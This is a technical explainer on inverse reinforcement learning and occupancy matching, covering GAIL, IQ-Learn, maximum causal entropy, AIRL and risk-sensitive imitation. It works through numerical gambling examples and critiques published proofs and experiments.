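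### The max-min objective

Ho and Ermon combined matching and entropy in one objective. They wrote it in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards it is

max over r, min over π: J_E(r) − J_π(r) − H(π) − ψ(r)

where J_E(r) and J_π(r) are the average returns of the expert and the learner under the reward r, and ψ is a penalty on the reward, called the regulariser. An inner search finds the learner's best policy for the current reward. An outer search then changes the reward to increase the expert's lead over the learner.

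Suppose there is no penalty, the expert chooses Steady 73 per cent of the time, and the search starts from a reward of zero everywhere. At first the learner chooses Steady half the time. The outer search can increase the expert's lead by raising the reward for Steady, but the learner then chooses Steady more often. The search stops when the learner also reaches 73 per cent, because changing the reward no longer increases the lead.

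Ho and Ermon prove the general result that if ψ is constant, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They describe IRL as the dual of a matching problem, in which the learner maximises entropy subject to the constraint that it visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. Each pair's reward is the Lagrange multiplier of its constraint, which measures how much the maximum entropy would change if the constraint were shifted slightly.

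Many rewards lead to the same policy, and the starting point of a gradient search influences which one it finds. In the example, a simple gradient search would end with rewards of about 0.29 for choosing Steady and for reaching Middle, −0.29 for choosing Gamble, and −0.14 for reaching High or Low. A search that started elsewhere could have found a reward of 1 for choosing Steady and 0 for everything else, which leads to the same policy.

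A regulariser that isn't constant changes the matching problem. Let x(s,a) be the difference between the expert's and the learner's discounted visit counts (the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ). Ho and Ermon show that the resulting policy minimises

ψ*(x) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r)]

The penalty on rewards therefore determines how the learner measures its distance from the expert:

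| Rewards that ψ allows or favours | Mismatch that the learner minimises, apart from the entropy term |
|---|---|
| All rewards equally | No mismatch allowed |
| Only weighted sums of features, with squared weights summing to at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature totals |
| Only weighted averages of features | Largest shortfall in any one feature |
| Ho and Ermon's own regulariser | Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reflects how well a classifier can tell the learner from the expert |
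| Rewards with small squares, averaged over the expert's and the learner's behaviour | χ² divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the two |

The fourth row is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier D to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner receives a reward of −log D, which is higher for pairs that look like the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the learner, as in the generative adversarial networks that produce realistic images.

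If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best classifier can only guess. D is then ½ for every pair, and the reward is log 2 everywhere, which is one of the constant rewards that explain nothing. The last row of the table has the same property. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, show that its optimal reward is

r(s,a) = (1/c) · (d_E(s,a) − d_L(s,a)) / (d_E(s,a) + d_L(s,a))

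where c sets the strength of the penalty. A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner gets a reward of 1/(2c), but the reward falls to zero as the frequencies become equal. An entropy bonus stops the learner just short of a match and so preserves some of the reward, but Ho and Ermon used no such bonus in eight of their nine tasks.

Current methods have mostly replaced lists of features with neural networks but keep the max-min objective. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* presents occupancy matching and its descendant IQ-Learn among the main modern methods. The Google Maps system also uses occupancy matching, according to Kang and colleagues. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for the value function Q instead of the reward and converts between the two with r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Q determines the soft policy directly, so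 IQ-Learn doesn't need the inner search.

### A perfect match is a perfect copy

An occupancy measure determines the Markovian policy that produced it. To find the probability of an action in a state, we divide the frequency of the pair by the total frequency of the state:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,b), where the sum runs over all actions b

This works in every state the policy visits, provided the policy stays the same over time, because the discounted measure adds up all time steps. If the policy changes, the learner has to match the frequencies at each step separately.

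If a learner exactly matches a Markovian expert's occupancy measure in the same environment, every run is therefore as likely under the learner's policy as under the expert's. Their return distributions are then the same under any reward, even a random one like the payment in Pot. For this kind of expert, the occupancy measure determines the variance of the return only in combination with the transition probabilities and the reward. Even that combination doesn't determine the variance if the expert's choices depend on earlier luck, as an expert's attitude to risk can require.

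If a perfect match only copies the expert, the learner could get the same result from behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's actions directly. Any advantage of matching occupancies must therefore appear when the copy is imperfect. A small mistake can take a cloned policy into a state that the demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make another. GAIL trains the policy in the environment and penalises it for reaching states the expert doesn't visit.

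Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. In controlling a humanoid body, GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60 per cent. With a four-legged robot, two feature-matching methods did worse than random actions. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, moving an arm to a target. GAIL needed about as much practice as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

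More recent experiments by Kang and colleagues are less favourable to matching. In a simulated lunar landing with a single demonstration, cloning achieved 103 per cent of the expert's average score and IQ-Learn 84 per cent, although the scores varied a lot between attempts. With 15 demonstrations, both achieved about 107 per cent. This task is much simpler than controlling a humanoid, so the results don't contradict Ho and Ermon's, but they suggest that matching isn't always worth the extra effort when the only aim is imitation.

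### Too few demonstrations

With little data, an exact match is undesirable. The single recording of an expert crossing a five-by-five grid contains 9 of the 100 possible state-action pairs. A learner that matched it exactly would have to avoid the other 91, though the recording gives no reason to think they are bad. Ho and Ermon give this as one reason to replace the exact constraints with a softer penalty.

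Luck can make an exact match impossible. Suppose the only recording shows an expert who gambles at even odds and reaches High. The recorded frequency of Low is zero, but a learner that always gambles reaches Low half the time, so no policy matches the recording. Without a penalty, the outer search could keep raising the reward in High and lowering it in Low, and the expert's apparent advantage in reward over the learner would grow without limit. A suitable penalty ψ keeps the reward finite, and the learner's closest match is still to gamble every time. More data would also help, because after 100 gambles the recorded share of wins would usually be within ten percentage points of one half.

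### When the environment changes

A learner may have to act in an environment whose transition probabilities differ from the expert's, as when one car learns from recordings of another. We can work out when an exact match remains possible. Any policy's occupancy measure satisfies

Σ d(s′,b) = (1 − γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s,a) P(s′|s,a)

for every state s′. The left-hand side sums over actions b to give the total frequency of s′. The right-hand side adds up the ways of getting there, which are starting in s′, with probability p₀(s′), or arriving from another pair. If the same d satisfies this equation with both the expert's probabilities P_E and the learner's P_L, subtracting one version from the other gives

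Σ d(s,a) (P_E(s′|s,a) − P_L(s′|s,a)) = 0

The learner therefore can't match the expert's occupancy measure exactly unless the differences in their dynamics cancel out or affect only state-action pairs that the expert never visits. For example, an expert whose gamble succeeds with probability 3/4 reaches High in 75 per cent of runs by always gambling, but a learner whose gamble succeeds with probability 0.4 can reach it in at most 40 per cent.

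In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) match only state frequencies. They argue that the learner shouldn't copy the expert's actions, because a different environment may require different actions to reach the same goal.

But matching states can make the learner copy the expert's bad luck. In an example based on theirs, the action Try leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and Quit leads to a bad state, which gives −1. Try always works for the learner, but 10 per cent of the time it takes the expert to the bad state. If the expert always chooses Try, a learner that matches the expert's state frequencies has to choose Quit 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, this reduces the learner's average return from 9 to 7.2.

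Viano and colleagues also give a test for whether the learner can match the expert's state frequencies. They write the match as a set of linear equations for the learner's action probabilities and compare the ranks of two matrices to see whether the equations have a solution. Passing this test is necessary for a match but not sufficient, because the solution may contain negative probabilities. If Try fails 10 per cent of the time for the learner and never for the expert, the equations are solvable, but the learner would have to choose Try with probability 1.11 and Quit with probability −0.11.

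Their upper bound on the loss from a mismatch is γR/(1 − γ)² times the size of the mismatch, where R is the largest absolute reward. The size of the mismatch is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action. In the example the mismatch is 0.2, so the bound is 18. Returns can only range from −9 to 9, so the loss could never exceed 18 anyway, and the bound is of no practical use here.

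One proposed remedy is to train the learner with an opponent that sometimes takes control and chooses the worst action. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10 per cent of the time causes all the failures needed for a match, so the learner itself can always try. In grid-world experiments, this method performed well as the mismatch grew, but it sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary method when the mismatch was small. It works best with a rough estimate of the size of the mismatch.

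### Why a match need not reveal the reward

A learner that could not match the expert in a new environment might still do well there if it knew the expert's reward. Kang and colleagues argue that occupancy matching doesn't provide this. Their argument uses the Bellman error, which measures how far a value function is from satisfying Bellman's equation. Take a fixed reward r and let Q be the learner's value function under it, without an entropy bonus. The Bellman error under the expert's policy is

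e(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a)

where the expert's policy chooses the next action a′. Kang and colleagues prove that, if the expert and the learner start from the same state and action,

Σ d_E(s,a) e(s,a) = Σ d_E(s,a) r(s,a) − Σ d_L(s,a) r(s,a)

The right-hand side is the gap in average return, multiplied by 1 − γ. If the gap is zero, the errors average to zero, but they don't all have to be zero.

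For example, suppose the expert walks down each of two corridors equally often, and each corridor ends in a choice. The expert's action is worth 1 more than the learner's at the end of the first corridor and 1 less at the end of the second. The Bellman errors in the corridors are γ and −γ. They cancel out, and the expert and learner have equal average returns, although they choose differently at both ends. Kang and colleagues conclude that we can't use Bellman's equation to work out the reward from a value function obtained by occupancy matching.

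The lemma is correct, but it concerns equal returns under one fixed reward, a weaker condition than equal occupancy measures. In the corridor example, the learner and the expert take the final actions with different frequencies. If all the frequencies were equal, the learner would act like the expert wherever the expert goes, and the Bellman error would be zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. The lemma therefore describes a problem with partial or approximate matches. Even an exact match would not identify the reward, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the policy.

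Kang and colleagues' remedy is to assume a known reward for one anchor action in each state and to choose the Q that minimises the average of

−log π_Q(a|s) + [a is the anchor action] · (r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a))²

where π_Q is the soft policy for Q, V is its soft value, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first term makes the policy fit the recorded actions, which determines the differences between the values of actions in the same state. The second term uses the anchor's reward to determine their level. The guarantee that this recovers the true reward covers only the states that the expert reaches.

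Random transitions complicate the second term because each recording shows only one next state. Suppose Gamble is the anchor action, with a known reward of 0, the odds are even, and γ = 1. The correct value of Gamble is 1, but the recorded next state is worth either 2 or 0, so even the correct value gives a squared error of 1 every time. Kang and colleagues' algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a second function to estimate the average value of the next state. It uses this estimate to subtract the part of the squared error due to chance, which leaves zero in this example.

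One test of GLADIUS used a standard problem from economics, in which the manager of a bus company decides when to replace engines. Maintenance costs more as mileage rises, mileage rises by a random amount, and a replacement has a fixed cost. With simulated records of 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's estimates of the reward were off by 0.5 per cent on average, compared with 113 per cent for IQ-Learn. More data didn't help IQ-Learn, whose error was 114 per cent with 50 buses and 119 per cent with 5,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GLADIUS's objective includes the known reward of the anchor action and IQ-Learn's does not. But if IQ-Learn's objective doesn't identify the reward, we would expect its error to persist even with 100 times as much data.

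GLADIUS was less accurate where the manager's behaviour gave it no data. No manager in the simulated records chose maintenance at a mileage of 10, where its true reward was −10. GLADIUS estimated that reward as −9.4 with data from 1,000 buses and −13.7 with data from 50.

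## What goes wrong when a method treats luck as the expert's choice?

Maximum-entropy IRL began with a formula that handles luck incorrectly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), gave each whole run a probability that grows exponentially with its return. Snoswell and colleagues write the model as

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

where τ is a run, R(τ) is its return, q(τ) is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Without chance, this is a reasonable description of a soft expert. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one run, so choosing actions amounts to choosing a run. With chance, the expert can choose Gamble but can't choose High. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, point out that the formula implies an expert with enough control over the environment to follow any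 high-reward run with high probability.

### An expert who can load the coin

In the Steady and Gamble example with even odds, γ = 1 and payments of 1 in Middle, 2 in High and 0 in Low, there are only three possible runs:

| Run | q(τ) | exp(return) | Product | Probability in the model | Probability for a soft expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, then Middle | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 39.3% | 50% |
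| Gamble, then High | ½ | 7.39 | 3.69 | 53.4% | 25% |
| Gamble, then Low | ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 25% |

The model predicts that the expert gambles about 61 per cent of the time, although the two actions have the same average return. It also predicts that 88 per cent of gambles win, although the coin is fair.

Both errors come from the way the model computes values. Working backwards from the end of a run, it uses

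Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where the correct formula is r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]. This gives Gamble a value of log((1 + e²)/2), or about 1.43, instead of 1. The same number would result if the expert could load the coin, at a price equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the loaded odds and the true ones (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). The expert's best deal would be to raise the probability of winning to 0.88. It would then collect 1.76 on average and pay 0.33 for the loading, which leaves 1.43.

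The error is never negative, and for small spreads it is about half the variance of the next state's value. It can be much larger for rare prizes. A ticket with a one in a thousand chance of paying 20 is worth 0.02 on average, but the model assigns it a value of about 13. The error also grows as the observer assumes the expert is closer to optimal. If the soft scale σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the model assigns Gamble a value of 1.93, close to the best possible outcome. An expert who enjoyed risk might value Gamble that highly, but the formula gives every expert this taste for risk.

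The prediction also depends on how the observer records the luck. If Gamble always leads to Pot, and the observer gives Pot its average payment of 1, the model correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either option. If the observer instead splits Pot into High and Low, the expert faces the same choice, but the predicted chance of choosing Gamble rises to 61 per cent.

The 2008 paper recognised that transitions can be random. According to *A way to resolve ambiguity in choosing decision distributions during imitation learning*, an online summary of the paper, it assumed that this randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This is reasonable for drivers choosing roads, since a turn nearly always leads to the intended street, but it fails for Gamble.

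### What happens to the inferred reward

Suppose an expert chooses Steady and Gamble equally often, and an observer knows every payment except the one in High. The correct value for that payment is 2. For the trajectory model to predict an even choice, the payment x must satisfy log((1 + eˣ)/2) = 1, which gives x ≈ 1.49. The model overestimates the appeal of gambling, so a smaller payment is enough to explain the expert's behaviour.

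This calculation uses only the expert's choices. Fitting the model to whole runs by maximum likelihood also uses the outcomes, which makes the estimate worse here. A quarter of the runs end in High, and the model reproduces this share when x ≈ 0.76. At that payment, it predicts that the expert gambles only 37 per cent of the time. If all three payments are unknown, the best fit always gives High and Low the same payment, whatever the expert does. This is because the model predicts that an expert who preferred High would win more than half of the gambles, but with a fair coin and enough data, the share of wins is close to half.

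The algorithms that Ziebart and colleagues published compute their model's state frequencies only approximately. Snoswell and colleagues showed this in a reanalysis that first appeared in 2020, and the original authors confirmed it. The algorithms take action probabilities from the flawed values but then use the true transition probabilities to work out where the actions lead. In the example, they would give 1.49, while an exact algorithm would give 0.76.

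Snoswell and colleagues prove the discrepancy with an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published algorithms give every state the same frequency under any reward, whereas the model's exact frequencies are higher for states with higher rewards. The proof is correct about the model, but no expert could influence which state comes next in such an environment, so the algorithms' approximate frequencies are the realistic ones.

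They also derive the model in a new way, as the distribution over runs that is closest to the environment's own dynamics in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all those that match the expert's average feature totals. They interpret the result as a policy that can change over time. But when transitions are random, generally no policy can produce this distribution, just as no policy can win 88 per cent of fair gambles.

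Their exact algorithm nonetheless did much better than the published ones on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares where the agent can slip. The error was the value lost by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, it was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for its 2010 revision. The comparison did not include a method that separates luck from choice.

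More demonstrations did not bring the exact algorithm's error down to zero. Even an optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of FrozenLake runs. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed runs from the data, the error disappeared, as we would expect if the model treats a fall through the ice as partly deliberate. But removing failures doesn't always solve the problem. In the Steady and Gamble example, discarding every lost gamble would raise the estimate for High only from 0.76 to 1.17.

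The exact algorithm also predicted taxi routes in Porto better than the 2008 algorithm did, on a network of 292,604 road segments. Transitions in this network were deterministic, so the result concerns the quality of the computation, not the treatment of luck.

### Maximum causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected the model by conditioning each choice only on information the expert has when making it. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL, the unknown process is the expert's policy and the known one is the environment. The environment's outcome probabilities therefore stay fixed while the method searches for the maximum-entropy policy.

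The solution is the soft policy, with values that follow the recursion

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), where the sum runs over all actions

The exponentials now apply only to actions. The expert can't influence which state follows its chosen action, so the action's value is the average of the possible next states' values. Gamble is then worth 1, and the model predicts an even choice.

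With the correction, the probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the reward, so a win or a loss has no direct effect on the estimate. If the expert chooses evenly between the options, an observer who knows the other two payments will correctly infer that High pays 2. An observer who knows none of the payments learns only that High and Low pay as much on average as Middle. The trajectory model appeared to determine the individual payments only because it treated the results of a fair coin as evidence of the expert's indifference.

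Without chance, each action has only one possible next state to average over, so the two models agree. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL.

### The RiskyPath test

In December 2020, ten years after the correction, Freire and colleagues published RiskyPath, a task that checks whether an algorithm mistakes luck for the expert's choice. It belongs to DERAIL, a set of small diagnostic problems that, like software unit tests, are each designed to isolate one possible fault.

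In RiskyPath, the agent can take a safe route to the goal through one intermediate state, or try a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap. The goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the trap −100, and the agent stays in whichever it reaches until the run ends after five steps. The safe route has a much higher average return, but an agent whose shortcut succeeds reaches the goal one step earlier and earns 1 more.

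In the trajectory model, the successful shortcut therefore has ½ · e ≈ 1.36 times the weight of the quickest safe run. The failed shortcut has practically no weight, because the exponential of a return in the negative hundreds is almost zero, so making the trap ten times worse would change almost nothing. Under the true reward, the model predicts that the expert prefers the shortcut. If the expert takes the safe route, an observer using the model has to infer a distorted reward to explain it.

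Freire and colleagues gave each imitation and IRL algorithm demonstrations from an optimal expert and ran it 15 times. The trajectory-level algorithm performed poorly, while the causal one performed well. The other algorithms, including behavioural cloning, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, avoided the problem. Freire and colleagues attribute this to these algorithms examining individual state-action pairs instead of whole runs. RiskyPath has only four states, so it can show that an algorithm has the fault but not how much it matters in realistic problems. An algorithm may also choose the safe route despite having learned the wrong reward.

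### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier against the learner as GAIL does, but gives the classifier a particular form:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

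D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert, and π is the learner's policy. The function g is supposed to become the reward, while h absorbs any potential-based shaping.

If the learner matches the expert, the best classifier gives ½ everywhere, so f must equal log π(a|s). For a soft expert, this is the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). When transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward and h equals V, each up to a constant. Their proof also requires a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of these links must connect all the states.

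AIRL's rewards did transfer in the paper's experiments. In one, AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged robot running normally, and that reward was then used to train a new policy for the robot with two legs disabled. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred directly, scored −59.

The argument for recovering the reward fails when outcomes are random. The learner's probability of choosing Gamble is the same whether the gamble later wins or loses, so a perfect classifier requires the same f for both outcomes. Only h(High) and h(Low) could make the two values of f differ, so they must be equal. Neither state offers a choice, so the inferred payments in High and Low must be equal too. An exact fit of the trajectory model gives the same wrong answer.

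Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments f is a single-sample estimate of the advantage. With the true reward and values, f would be 0.31 for a winning gamble and −1.69 for a losing one. The average is −0.69, or log ½, the correct advantage. But the classifier judges each transition separately. It would give a winning gamble a 73 per cent probability of coming from the expert and a losing gamble 27 per cent, although both are equally common among the expert's runs and the learner's. Training would correct this by pushing f away from the true values.

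The failure may not always occur. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL recovered the true reward in a 16-state problem with a randomly drawn transition matrix. But their proof of recovery assumes deterministic transitions, and the gambling example shows that this assumption matters.

They also argue that if the true reward depends only on the state, any other state-only reward that explains the same behaviour must be correct in every environment. The proof requires all the possible next states of a given state to have the same potential, but when transitions are random, only the average potential of the next states has to be the same for every action. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too idealised. They instead require P − I to have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities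 between n states under the expert's policy. They show that large random matrices very probably satisfy this condition, and attribute poor transfer to unstable training.

The rank condition isn't sufficient either. The gambling example satisfies it if we add an end state that leads only to itself. But even with a state-only reward, an observer can't tell an expert who values Middle at 1 and High at 2 from one who doesn't care where they end up. The condition doesn't rule out this ambiguity because P averages over the expert's actions, while the restriction on the reward has to hold for each action separately.

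### Averaging over luck inside the classifier

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace AIRL's single next state with an average over all of them:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

The true odds are rarely available to the learner, so it computes the average with a learned transition model. In the gambling example, putting the true values into φ gives f = 0 + 1 − 1.69 = −0.69, or log ½, for every gamble, won or lost. Training the classifier therefore no longer moves f away from the true values.

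Zhan and colleagues prove that R and the shaped reward lead to the same soft policy under any transition probabilities, provided the average in the shaping term uses those probabilities. Like any potential shaping, this lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, φ(s), so the action probabilities don't change.

The theorem guarantees the right behaviour but not the right reward. Unlike AIRL's g(s), R can depend on the action here, so potential shaping still leaves the reward ambiguous.

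Two further theorems limit the damage from an inaccurate transition model. Let ε be the bound on the model's average error, measured in total variation distance, n the number of states and R_max the largest absolute reward. For every reward in the true feasible set, the feasible set under the learned model contains one that differs from it by at most

γ n ε R_max / (1 − γ)

The difference between the optimal values in the true problem and in the learned one is at most

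ε R_max (γ + (1 + γ)n) / (1 − γ)²

Both bounds shrink to zero with ε, but they are too loose to be of much use. In a problem with 25 states, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the second is about 507,000ε. Values in that problem can't differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0004. In the robot experiments the states are continuous, so n is infinite. The second bound also concerns the learned policy's value in the learned model under the learned reward, so it doesn't directly limit how badly that policy could do in the real environment.

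### Experiments with added noise

Zhan and colleagues tested their method on five control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They made the tasks random by adding Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at each step, without telling the agent. The noise was large enough to reduce the expert's score at balancing a double pendulum from 9,357 to between 108 and 140. The comparison included GAIL, AIRL and DAC, a relative of GAIL that reuses earlier experience and so needs less practice. These are the best scores on the three walking and running tasks:

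| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 10 | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Hopper, 1,000 | 1,516 | 2,747 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah, 10 | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| HalfCheetah, 1,000 | 1,114 | 736 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Walker2d, 10 | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d, 1,000 | 3,269 | 1,431 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

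The new method has a clear advantage with 10 demonstrations, even though GAIL and AIRL trained for 10 million steps on these tasks and the new method for only 1 million. With 1,000 demonstrations, the advantage is mostly small, and DAC is slightly ahead on Walker2d. On Hopper, several methods beat the expert by a wide margin, so a high score there isn't evidence that a method has identified the expert's goal.

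These results don't isolate the effect of how the method treats luck, because the method also uses its transition model to generate artificial practice data, which speeds up learning with or without noise. Zhan and colleagues tested the shaping without this extra data on Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, where it scored 2,695, against 2,799 for the full method and 2,007 for DAC. But AIRL, which uses a single next state, scored 2,744 on the same task with its longer practice. Zhan and colleagues don't report an experiment that changes only whether the method uses a single next state or the average. None of the five tasks offers a choice between a safe route and a gamble, as RiskyPath does.

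They also tested the method on two Atari games, where outcomes are random because the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With 10 demonstrations, the method scored 323 on Space Invaders, against 148 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 446 for the expert. On BattleZone, it scored 14,400, against 1,200 for the adapted AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. The gaps are large, but individual scores varied a lot, and limited computing resources kept the test to two games.

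Relying on a transition model has a drawback, which is clearest when there is no luck to correct for. On HalfCheetah without noise, the method scored 6,510, while DAC scored 10,102 and the expert scored 13,499. Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors in the model accumulated because the task's dynamics are complicated. In a separate test on the noisy version, larger networks predicted transitions more accurately and also led to better scores, though the gains shrank as the networks grew.

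Even a perfect transition model would give the method only an average. If the values in High and Low were both 1 instead of 2 and 0, E[φ(s′)] would be the same, and so would f. If an expert chose Steady because Gamble might yield nothing, the method could account for the choice only by inferring a lower average reward for Gamble.

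## What does occupancy matching miss when the expert cares about risk?

An expert who cares about risk often acts differently after a win than after a loss. The occupancy measure doesn't record this, because it lists how often the expert takes each action in each state but not what happened earlier in the same run. A learner that matches it gets the expert's average return, but its returns may be spread quite differently, even with a perfect match and unlimited data.

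### Equal occupancies, different returns

Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a three-step example. The expert first moves at random, with equal probability, to the state Rich, where the reward is 1, or Poor, where it is 0. Both lead to Last, where the expert can choose a reward of 1 or 0. It chooses 1 if it came from Poor and 0 if it came from Rich, so its total reward is always 1.

Over many runs, the expert takes each payment in Last half the time. A Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure must do the same, but it can't take account of where it came from:

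| Run | Total | Probability for the expert | Probability for the Markovian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, then take 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| Poor, then take 1 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Rich, then take 0 | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Rich, then take 1 | 2 | 0 | ¼ |

The expert and the copy both average 1, but the copy gets 0 and 2 a quarter of the time each. The two cumulative curves lie ¼ apart from 0 to 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. No other Markovian policy gets closer. A Markovian policy that takes 0 in Last with probability q has a total of 0 with probability q/2 and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2. These probabilities add up to ½ for any q, and both totals are 1 away from the expert's, so the distance is always 0.5.

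Matching the expert's occupancy measure perfectly reproduces the expert's behavior only if the expert is Markovian, and this expert isn't. For every expert, Markovian or not, some Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure. Lazzati and Metelli give this as one reason why most imitation methods search only among Markovian policies, and it is a good reason if only the average return matters.

The expert in this example is a little odd, because it chooses a certain total of 1 when always taking 1 would give a total of 1 or 2, which is first-order stochastically dominant. An expert who dislikes variance enough might still do this. Always taking 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so an expert who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the certain 1. But the same problem arises with experts who never choose a dominated option.

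### Why the reward earned so far matters

Suppose an expert needs a total of at least 2 to pay the rent and cares about nothing else. It first receives 1 or 0 at random, as before, but in Last it now chooses between Steady, which pays 1, and Gamble, which pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. After a 1, the expert chooses Steady, which is certain to cover the rent. After a 0, it chooses Gamble, which covers the rent half the time, because Steady can't cover it at all. The expert therefore pays the rent in three quarters of runs. A Markovian policy pays it in only half, however it mixes the two actions. All these policies have an average return of 1.5.

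This expert maximises the average of a utility function, which converts each total return into a number that expresses how much the expert values it. Here the function jumps from 0 to 1 at a total of 2. With most utility functions, the best action depends on how much the expert has already earned. The exponential utility U(z) = −exp(−z) is an exception. If the expert has already earned g, then

U(g + z) = exp(−g) · U(z)

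so the earlier earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same factor and can't change which is best. Howard and Matheson analysed this kind of utility in 1972, in the first work on risk in MDPs.

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, also makes past earnings matter. We can write it as

CVaR = max over ν of [ν − (1/α) · average of max(ν − Z, 0)]

where Z is the return. For a fixed ν, the expert loses something only when its return falls short of ν, so it matters how close the expert already is to ν.

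For example, suppose a run first pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the expert then chooses between Steady, which pays 1, and Gamble, which pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. The expert wants to maximise its mean return plus its CVaR at level ¼. After a 10, it should gamble, because this raises the mean and even a lost gamble leaves the run outside the worst quarter. After a 0, gambling would raise the overall mean by 0.5 but lower the CVaR from 1 to 0, so Steady is better. This expert therefore gambles when it is ahead, unlike the expert with rent to pay, which gambled when it was behind.

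An expert maximizing CVaR or expected utility can act optimally using only the current state and the total reward earned so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed this for CVaR in 2011, and Bäuerle and Rieder showed it for expected utility in 2014.

### Matching the tail as well as the mean

The first attempts to make imitation sensitive to risk kept Markovian policies and added CVaR to the objective. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared 250 runs of GAIL's policies with 250 runs of the experts on each of two simulated robots, Hopper and Humanoid, and found that GAIL's policies had more very costly runs. Its method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), therefore adds a penalty to GAIL's objective for the average cost of the learner's worst 10 per cent of runs. The expert's true costs are unknown, so RAIL calculates each run's cost from the scores of GAIL's classifier. The paper found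 less tail risk in RAIL's policies than in GAIL's.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that RAIL ignores the expert's own risk. RAIL compares the learner's mean and tail with the expert's mean alone, so it discourages bad runs even if the expert readily accepts them. Santara and colleagues intended RAIL to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's preferences. This may be what we want from a surgical robot, but it doesn't imitate the expert's attitude to risk.

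Lacotte and colleagues also could not reproduce GAIL's poor tail performance using the same GAIL code. This did not surprise them, because the simulated tasks were deterministic and only randomness in the policies' actions could make the returns vary.

Their alternative, RS-GAIL, compares tails with tails. In terms of rewards, the learner tries to minimise

J_E(r) − J_π(r) + λ · (CVaR_E(r) − CVaR_π(r))

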